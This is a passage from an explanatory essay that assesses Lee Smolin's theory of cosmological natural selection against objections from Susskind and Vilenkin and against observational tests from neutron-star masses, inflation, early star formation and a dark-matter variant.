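Susskind's other reason was that no information could pass from a black hole to a new universe, which would therefore have no special resemblance to its parent. He had long held that all the information about whatever falls into a black hole stays in the outside world. Stephen Hawking had argued in the 1970s that black holes destroy this information, but in July 2004 he announced that he had changed his mind.

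Smolin answered that information in a new universe would be inaccessible to us but not destroyed, and that quantum theory allows for observers who cannot see everything. He added that string theorists had described only unusual black holes in detail, such as those with nearly the greatest possible charge. Susskind had also cited a proposal by Gary Horowitz and Juan Maldacena for how information might escape, but Maldacena had told Smolin by email that it would be false if singularities rebound into a second large region. If so, the proposal depends on rebounds not happening and cannot be used as independent evidence against them.

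Later work has supported each side on a different point. Since 2019, calculations in simplified models of gravity have strengthened the case that information comes out in the radiation from an evaporating black hole, as Susskind expected, but they do not establish what happens at the singularity. Work in loop quantum gravity, an approach that Smolin helped to found, supports a rebound for the universe as a whole. McCabe cites a 2006 review by Abhay Ashtekar, according to which gravity becomes repulsive at extreme density and turns a contracting universe into an expanding one. McCabe still called a rebound inside a black hole "highly speculative". Even if one happens, it does not follow that it would change the constants slightly, as Smolin's theory also requires.

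### What counts as one black hole?

The fitness function counts black holes, and Susskind doubted that this count was well defined. If every star in the visible universe eventually became a black hole, there would be about 10²² black holes. If those in each galaxy then fell into a central black hole, only about 10¹¹ would remain. By the strict definition, which considers the whole history of spacetime, black holes that merge were a single black hole all along, so the smaller number is correct.

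In Smolin's original theory, each black hole produces one universe. He knew of rough calculations in which the number varied, and said that the theory would be easy to disprove if the number grew at least in proportion to the black hole's mass. Vaas cites work by Claude Barrabès and Valeri Frolov suggesting that the number might grow with mass. Selection would then favour very massive black holes over numerous ones. Vaas also asks whether a merger produces another universe, and what happens to offspring universes when their parent black holes merge or evaporate.

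The theory's predictions depend on whether selection favours a greater number of black holes or more mass in them. Bramante and Raj consider dark matter particles that collect inside white dwarfs, the remnants of ordinary stars, and turn them into black holes over about 100 trillion years. In their calculation, lighter particles produce a black hole that swallows the whole star, which puts more mass into black holes. Heavier particles produce a rapid succession of small black holes that evaporate, which makes the number of black holes larger. We would need a theory of what happens inside a black hole to know which outcome selection would favour.

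### Black holes from empty space

In October 2006 Vilenkin, in *On cosmic natural selection*, claimed to have found a small change that would increase the number of black holes. As matter thins out, the energy of empty space will come to dominate our universe completely. Space with a positive Λ has a tiny temperature T, and quantum fluctuations in it occasionally produce a black hole. In Planck units, the rate for black holes of mass M, in a given volume and time, is roughly

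rate ≈ exp(−M/T), with T = √(Λ/3) ÷ 2π

For the observed Λ and the lightest black holes, the rate is about exp(−10⁶¹). But if Λ is constant, space expands forever and produces infinitely many of these black holes, which would eventually outnumber those formed from stars. Their rate is also extremely sensitive to Λ. Raising Λ by 1% raises T by about half a percent, which multiplies the rate by roughly exp(5 × 10⁵⁸). If Vilenkin is right, our universe is far from a peak.

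Infinite totals cannot be compared, so Vilenkin assumed that selection favours the highest rate. Before replying, Smolin removed the need for this assumption. He pointed out that expansion creates so much volume that the first of these black holes should appear after a finite time, about 10⁶¹ times the present age of the universe, and that they would outnumber the others not long afterwards.

Smolin then objected to extrapolating that far. Physicists cannot confidently predict what will happen at energies ten times higher than those they have tested, and Vilenkin's argument extends present laws over sixty powers of ten in time. The formula also favours the lightest black holes, for which the approximations behind it are least reliable. Under some proposals for quantum gravity, they could not form at all. If we count only the heaviest black holes, the wait for one to form would be longer than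 any vacuum in the string landscape is likely to last.

These objections give reasons to doubt cosmological natural selection but do not refute it. Vilenkin's calculation uses a standard approximation, and he argued that no conservation law forbids such fluctuations, so their rate should not be zero. McCabe judged Vilenkin's argument a serious potential problem, but one that rests on untested and controversial physics.

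One of Smolin's replies was an analogy with biology. Given unlimited time, the same fluctuations would also produce strands of DNA, nearly all of them useless to any organism, and these would eventually outnumber all the DNA that living things have ever made. No one thinks this refutes Darwin, because his theory is about DNA from living cells. Smolin argued that he could likewise consider only universes that come from the black holes of ordinary astrophysics. Vilenkin had partly anticipated this by noting that whole stars would also appear as fluctuations and collapse into black holes, so Smolin has to exclude those stars as well as the black holes that form directly from empty space.

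Bramante and Raj suggest that it matters how quickly a universe produces black holes. In their version, most black holes form within 100 trillion years, long before the ones Vilenkin describes. This helps if we compare how many universes exist after a given time, but not under Smolin's fitness function, which counts by generations and so gives a universe's late offspring the same weight as its early ones.

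Vilenkin himself noted that the dark energy driving the acceleration might not be constant and might fall to zero or below before any black holes appeared, which would avoid the problem. In 2024 and 2025 the DESI survey, which maps the positions of millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. The evidence fell short of a discovery, and a weakening dark energy could still level off at a positive value, so that black holes would eventually form. Even if dark energy did vanish, Vilenkin thought that adjusting the constants of particle physics could create a long-lived vacuum with high energy, where the process would run much faster. Smolin replied that this matters only if a small adjustment would be enough, since the theory makes no predictions about universes with very different constants.

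### Does the theory need our universe to be typical?

Smolin had criticised Weinberg and Vilenkin for assuming that we are typical, but Vaas had already pointed out in 1998 that Smolin makes a similar assumption. His hypotheses imply that most universes are near a peak in black hole production, but not that ours is. If someone found a small change that would produce more black holes, a defender of the theory could say that our universe was one of the exceptions. Vaas concluded that no one could falsify the claim that our universe is nearly optimal. Vilenkin ended his paper with the same charge. Smolin later stated the assumption openly in *Temporal naturalism* (2013), beginning the prediction with "If our universe is typical".

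There are other ways to excuse a failed prediction. Smolin wrote that if only one constant were an exception, he would be tempted to keep taking the theory seriously, since real organisms are not perfectly adapted either. Bramante and Raj go further and call small changes to the constants a poor test. They cite an experiment in which biologists added eggs to kestrels' nests or removed them, and the birds had fewer grandchildren in both cases. Similarly, a change that gave our universe more black holes might leave its descendants with fewer. But defending the theory this way gives up the prediction that made it falsifiable.

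Smolin answers the charge about typicality by arguing that he assumes no more than any ordinary use of probability does. His theory generates an ensemble of universes, and he treats ours as a random member of it. Supporters of anthropic reasoning must also choose a smaller class in which we are typical. If black holes are the only source of universes, Smolin has the advantage of not having to make that choice.

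His treatment of Λ is closer to Weinberg's than this suggests. In 2004 he conjectured that the observed Λ might maximise the number of black holes. In *A perspective on the landscape problem* (2012), he instead used Weinberg's reasoning with black holes in place of observers. He argued that the number of black holes hardly depends on Λ as long as galaxies can form, so a typical universe should have a Λ near the largest value that allows galaxies.

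Smolin also gives up much of his advantage in his replies to Susskind and Vilenkin. In both, he allows that other processes may produce most universes, then considers only universes with a long line of black-hole ancestors. He denies that this weakens the theory, saying it was always about those universes. But he is still choosing an ensemble. If inflation produces most of the universes that contain life, a randomly chosen one of them probably has no such ancestry, and its constants need not be near a peak in black-hole production.

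The choice amounts to a claim about the history of our universe, so it is not arbitrary. A small change that clearly increased the number of black holes would be evidence against that claim, just as a much smaller Λ would have been evidence against Weinberg's combination of an ensemble and typical observers. But the case differs from that of DNA, because biologists can watch cells copy DNA and so have independent grounds for treating it separately from strands that form by chance. Nobody has comparable evidence that our universe came from a black hole.

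## What observations say about cosmological natural selection

If Smolin is right, almost no small change in the constants would give our universe more black holes. He proposed that astronomers might find such a change by measuring how heavy neutron stars get, working out how inflation happened, or finding out how easily massive stars form without carbon. The neutron-star test is the sharpest. In letters he exchanged with Susskind in 2004, Smolin wrote that he checked the new astrophysics papers every day for a neutron star massive enough to disprove his theory.

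### From the strange quark to the number of black holes

A neutron star forms when the core of a massive star collapses but stops short of becoming a black hole. Above an upper mass limit, a neutron star cannot support itself against its own gravity. If the limit were lower, some cores that now end as neutron stars would become black holes instead. Smolin's theory therefore implies that the limit should be about as low as the constants can make it without disrupting star formation.

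In the 1990s, Gerald Brown and Hans Bethe proposed a reason why the limit might be low. It involves kaons, short-lived particles that contain a strange quark and are heavier if the strange quark is heavier. Ordinary matter contains no kaons, but the core of a neutron star might:

1. Dense matter attracts negatively charged kaons, which lowers their effective mass. The denser the matter, the lower this mass.
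2. Compression also forces the electrons in the core to higher energies.
3. At about three times the density of an atomic nucleus, by Brown's calculations, an electron has enough energy to turn into a kaon and a neutrino.
4. Electrons cannot share a state, but kaons can all settle into the one with the lowest energy. They form a kaon condensate, which exerts little pressure.
5. The core then resists compression less, and the upper mass limit falls to about 1.5 solar masses.

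The condensate forms only if the strange quark's mass is below a critical value. In *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories* (1997), Smolin admitted that the calculations might be too rough to show whether the real mass is below this value. But the calculations become more accurate for lighter strange quarks, so he was fairly sure that a critical value exists. If the real mass is above it, a lighter strange quark would give our universe more black holes, contrary to the theory.

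Atoms consist of electrons and the two lightest kinds of quark, so the strange quark's mass could change a great deal without much effect on chemistry. Life would be possible with or without kaon condensates. The test therefore meets Smolin's requirement that observers should not need the predicted property.

Estimates differ on how much the limit affects the number of black holes. Brown, Lee and Rho (2008), in *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection*, estimated that there are about five times as many light black holes as there would be without the condensate. Vaas wrote that without the lowered limit there would be at most a tenth as many black holes. Bramante and Raj doubt that the limit matters much. Astronomers have found few objects of between 2 and 5 solar masses in X-ray binaries. If supernovas rarely leave remnants in that range, moving the limit within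 it would hardly change the number of black holes, and the strange quark's mass would not be a test of the theory.

The theory also requires that an even lighter strange quark would not produce more black holes. Brown and colleagues gave a reason it might not. In our galaxy, stars that start with more than about 18 solar masses tend to become black holes. If a lighter strange quark lowered that limit, less massive and much more common stars would also become black holes, and less carbon would escape into space to help form new massive stars.

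### How Smolin's threshold changed

In 1997 Smolin wrote that a neutron star above 2.5 solar masses would cleanly refute his theory. He added that anyone who fully trusted Brown and Bethe should find any mass above 1.5 troubling. At the time, all the well-measured neutron stars were below 1.5. In 2004 he predicted an upper limit of 1.6 solar masses and kept 2.5 as the mass that would certainly refute the theory. He again predicted about 1.6 in 2006, when the well-measured masses ran from 1.3 to 1.45.

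Brown and colleagues set a stricter threshold in 2008. They wrote that a neutron star of about 2 solar masses or more would cast serious doubt on the chain of reasoning from kaon condensation to cosmological natural selection, or falsify it. Astronomers had reported such a mass, 2.1 solar masses, for the pulsar J0751+1807, but had recently corrected it to 1.26.

The next challenging measurement, in 2010, held up. Astronomers reported that the pulsar J1614−2230 had a mass of 1.97 solar masses, with a small error. In *A perspective on the landscape problem*, Smolin changed his prediction to a limit below 2 solar masses. He cited work by James Lattimer and Madappa Prakash showing that models of kaon condensates allow limits of up to 2 solar masses, depending on their assumptions about dense matter. He called it disappointing that the new star could not count as a falsification. He also said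 that neutron stars of around 2.4 solar masses, then only roughly measured, would contradict the theory if confirmed.

This change had a basis in nuclear physics, and the 1997 argument did not depend on the figure of 1.6 solar masses. But Smolin made the change only after a star had exceeded that figure. It also made the test less informative, because a neutron star just under 2 solar masses could now either have a condensate or not.

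### The heaviest neutron stars

The most reliable mass measurements come from timing a pulsar's radio pulses. If the pulsar orbits a white dwarf and we see the orbit nearly edge-on, the pulses pass close to the white dwarf once per orbit, and its gravity delays them slightly. Astronomers use the size and shape of this delay, called the Shapiro delay, to work out the white dwarf's mass and the tilt of the orbit, and from those they can calculate the pulsar's mass.

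This method does not work for J0952−0607, the heaviest neutron star with a well-measured mass. It is a "black widow", a pulsar whose radiation is evaporating a small companion, and the gas streaming off the companion interferes with the radio signal. Astronomers instead use the companion's visible light, inferring the orbit's tilt from changes in brightness and the companion's speed from shifts in the spectrum. But most of the light comes from the side facing the pulsar, and that side moves more slowly than the companion's centre of mass. To correct for this, astronomers need a model of how the pulsar heats the companion.

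In 2022 Roger Romani's group reported a mass of 2.35 ± 0.17 solar masses for J0952−0607. Romani, Beleznay and colleagues (2025) used new images from the Keck telescope to narrow this to 2.35 ± 0.11 in *PSR J0952-0607*.

| Pulsar | Method | Mass (suns) | Above 1.6? | Above 2? | Above 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1614−2230 | pulse timing | 1.937 ± 0.014 | yes | no | no |
| J0740+6620 | pulse timing | 2.08 ± 0.07 | yes | probably | no |
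| J0952−0607 | companion's light | 2.35 ± 0.11 | yes | yes, by about three standard errors | probably not |

Romani and colleagues report leaving out the half-dozen velocities that fitted worst. Including them would have raised the mass to 2.55 solar masses, with a much poorer fit. They also had to pick out the right signal in some of the spectra by inspection, which they say made the result somewhat subjective. They cite the pulsar J0348+0432 as a warning. Astronomers had put its mass at 2.01 ± 0.04 using its companion's light, but radio timing later gave 1.81.

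Rotation complicates the comparison, because the upper mass limit normally refers to a star that does not spin. According to *Bayesian inferences on covariant density functionals from multimessenger astrophysical data* (Li, Tian and Sedrakian, 2025), fast rotation can support up to about 20% more mass. J0952−0607 spins 707 times a second, well below the speed that would tear it apart. Romani and colleagues estimate that a non-spinning star with the same central density would be only 0.026 solar masses lighter, assuming a radius of 12 kilometres.

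Li and colleagues conclude from the heavy pulsars combined that the upper mass limit for neutron stars is above 2.12 solar masses at three standard errors. With radio timing alone, that bound drops to 1.93. Smolin's prediction of a 1.6 limit has therefore failed. His 2012 prediction of a limit below 2 has probably failed too, but someone who trusts only radio timing could still defend it. No confirmed neutron star exceeds 2.5 solar masses. Li and colleagues list two heavier candidates: an object of about 2.6 solar masses in the gravitational-wave event GW190814, and a companion of the pulsar J0514−4002E with a mass between 2.09 and 2.71. Either could be a light black hole, so neither is firm evidence of a heavier neutron star.

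The theory depends on whether a star with a kaon condensate could reach 2.35 solar masses. In the models Smolin cited in 2012, such stars reach only about 2. Li and colleagues find that stars with only protons and neutrons in the core can reach 2.4 or 2.5 in their models, so the heavy pulsars do not require kaons. Theorists could perhaps raise the limit for stars with a condensate by assuming that particles repel each other more strongly at high density. But as Brown and colleagues noted, strong repulsion would also delay the condensate until much higher densities, and it might then never form. The heavy pulsars therefore suggest that the strange quark's mass is above the critical value. *A Natural Introduction to Fine-Tuning* (2020) had already called a neutron star of about 2.17 solar masses unfortunate for the theory.

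Smolin noted in 1997, and again in 2004, that a defender could escape such a result by claiming that the strange quark's mass cannot change on its own. If making it lighter also changed the difference in mass between neutrons and protons, that would hinder star formation and might reduce the number of black holes. Smolin answered that ad hoc additions like this can save almost any hypothesis, and that science progresses by rejecting hypotheses that need them. He would accept the claim about the strange quark only if it followed from a fundamental theory with strong experimental support of its own. No such theory exists, so the defence does not meet his standard.

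A better defence is that a heavy neutron star shows only that the strange quark's mass is above the critical value, not how far above. The theory makes predictions about small changes, and lowering the mass below the critical value might take a large one. But Smolin's 1997 version of the prediction is stricter. Whichever way we change a constant, the first significant effect on the number of black holes must be a decrease. If the strange quark's mass affects little else, its distance from the critical value does not matter.

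Smolin defended the theory in *Black holes in cosmological natural selection* (2014), a reply to letters in *Physics Today*, but did not mention neutron stars. One correspondent had suggested that stronger gravity would produce more black holes. Smolin answered that slightly stronger gravity would not make matter collapse directly, and that it could upset the coincidences that let stars make both carbon and oxygen. In their 2024 paper, Bramante and Raj thank Smolin for comments and discuss the 2.35-solar-mass pulsar, but cite no reply from him.

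### Black holes from the early universe

Black holes can also form without stars, from very dense patches in the first moments after the big bang. Few if any of these primordial black holes seem to exist, because Q, the size of the density fluctuations in the early universe, was so small. In 1997 the astrophysicist Joseph Silk objected that stronger fluctuations on small scales would have produced many more primordial black holes. Susskind made a similar objection about stronger fluctuations in general.

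Smolin replied that no constant in the standard model of particle physics controls the fluctuations, so the objection depends on how inflation worked. In the simplest theories, one constant λ, the strength with which the inflation field acts on itself, determines both the fluctuations and the amount of expansion. A larger λ gives stronger fluctuations but a much smaller universe:

size ∝ e^N, with N ∝ 1/√λ

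Suppose N is 60, roughly the least that inflation needs to explain why the universe looks so uniform. Making λ four times larger would reduce N to 30, and the universe would be e³⁰, or about 10¹³, times smaller in every direction. Smolin argued that the loss of stars would far outweigh the gain in primordial black holes. He predicted that inflation, if it happened, had a single field and a single constant, and that this constant has the smallest value that still lets galaxies form. If physicists confirmed a model in which another constant could strengthen the fluctuations without shrinking the universe, they would refute his theory.

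The formula also creates a difficulty when λ is smaller. Lowering λ by 1% would raise N from 60 to 60.3 and make the universe's volume about two and a half times larger. The fluctuations would be only about 1% weaker, which should make little difference to galaxies. Since the largest Λ that allows galaxies grows as Q³, and the measured Λ is nearly 90 times smaller than Weinberg's bound, Q could be about four times smaller before galaxies stopped forming. Our universe therefore does not seem to have the smallest λ that allows galaxies, and a slightly smaller λ should give it more black holes. The exponential that answers Silk's objection thus appears to count against Smolin's theory, much as it caused a problem for Garriga and Vilenkin's calculation of Q.

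The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, records the fluctuations. Smolin wrote in 2012 that strong non-Gaussianity, a departure from the bell-curve pattern expected from a single field, could falsify his prediction. The Planck satellite found no sign of it. That result is consistent with a single field, but many single-field models have more than one constant. Limits on gravitational waves from inflation have excluded some of the simplest models with one constant, including the one in which the field's energy grows as the fourth power of its value.

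Having one constant may not be enough to save Smolin's prediction, either. Bramante and Raj point out that in some currently favoured models, such as "hilltop" inflation, stronger fluctuations go with more expansion. Changing the constant could then produce both a larger universe and more primordial black holes. The prediction would fail if physicists confirmed such a model, but they have not yet confirmed any model of inflation.

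### Massive stars without carbon

In 1993, Tony Rothman and George Ellis argued that a universe of neutrons would produce more black holes. Smolin replied that gas clouds need carbon and oxygen to cool efficiently, which implies that massive stars should form less readily without them. Astronomers can check this by looking far enough back in time, because the universe contained no carbon until stars had made some.

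At least a few massive stars must have formed without carbon, or there would be no carbon today. Smolin argued in 1997 that a few would have been enough, because within several million years they would have enriched the surrounding gas with carbon, oxygen and dust, which would have helped many more massive stars form. Before that, the gas had to cool mainly through molecular hydrogen, which Smolin considered a poorer coolant than carbon monoxide. Molecular hydrogen also forms most readily on dust grains, which did not exist yet.

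Smolin conceded that the first massive stars might have formed efficiently even without heavy elements. If so, a universe without nuclei heavier than hydrogen would probably have more black holes than ours, because nuclear fusion would not delay the collapse of its stars, and his theory would be wrong. In 2006 he said that many very distant supernovas would be a sign of such efficient formation, and that nobody had seen them.

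The James Webb Space Telescope has since found surprisingly bright galaxies at redshifts of about 10 and above, so we see them as they were less than 500 million years after the big bang. Relating this discovery to Smolin's theory, Bramante and Raj write that Webb may already have detected plentiful early star formation, and that none of the explanations proposed for it relies particularly on carbon and oxygen.

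Even so, these galaxies are not a conclusive test. If a few massive stars can enrich their surroundings in several million years, a galaxy could have formed most of its stars from enriched gas long before Webb sees it. A conclusive test would need stars that formed from carbon-free gas and an estimate of how many of them became black holes. Webb's galaxies still make Smolin's expectation of little early star formation less plausible.

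Webb has also found what may be massive black holes in the early universe, though astronomers are still revising their masses. Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia (2026) asked in *How greedy is the Universe?* how close the universe has come to growing black holes as fast as gravity and gas dynamics allow. They found that the early universe produced only between a ten-millionth and a ten-thousandth of the entropy it would have produced at that limit. The main reason is that gas clouds that could collapse into a single black hole nearly always break up into stars instead.

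Izaurieta and colleagues describe their results as neutral about Smolin's theory, but suggest that any selection for black holes must be strongly constrained or inefficient. Their measure gives large black holes far more weight than small ones, whereas Smolin counts each black hole once. A cloud that breaks up into stars can leave many small black holes instead of one large one, so the result could score low on their measure but high on his.

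### A version with dark matter

Bramante and Raj accept that the three tests, taken at face value, could be said to have falsified the original theory. Because they consider small changes to the constants a poor test, they propose asking instead whether black-hole production is linked to the main activity of the universe, which they take to be stars producing entropy. The smallest stars will stop burning after about 10¹⁴ years, so they looked for a process that would turn the remains of such stars into black holes at around that time.

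Their candidate is the heavy dark matter particle that collects inside white dwarfs. The particles lose energy by hitting helium nuclei and sink to the centre, where they collapse into a small black hole once enough have gathered. In the new version of the theory, more than 75% of the ordinary matter in galaxies ends up in black holes, compared with about 1% of ordinary matter in the original.

To do this within 10¹⁴ years, the particle must have a mass between 10⁷ and 10¹¹ GeV, roughly ten million to a hundred billion times that of a proton. The effective target area of each proton or neutron, which determines how often the particle collides with them, must also be around 10⁻⁴² square centimetres. If the area were a thousand times smaller, the process would take about 10¹⁶ years. Physicists could look for such particles with large underground detectors, and astronomers could look for neutron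 stars heated by dark matter.

This gives experimenters something definite to search for, which the original theory did not. If dark matter is something else, this version is wrong. But Bramante and Raj also describe alternatives in which primordial black holes or clumps of dark matter destroy white dwarfs, so a failed search would not rule out their general approach. Finding the particle would not show that black holes produce universes, since it would destroy white dwarfs either way.

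The proposed link between stars and black holes is also a weaker test than the one it replaces. Smolin derived his prediction from his assumptions about reproduction and inheritance. Those assumptions do not imply that black holes should form at about the time that stars burn out, and Bramante and Raj support the idea mainly by comparison with organisms that reproduce over roughly their own lifetimes. If most black holes come from white dwarfs, the upper mass limit of neutron stars has little effect on the number of black holes. The heavy pulsars would then no longer count against the theory, but only because it would no longer make the prediction they contradict.
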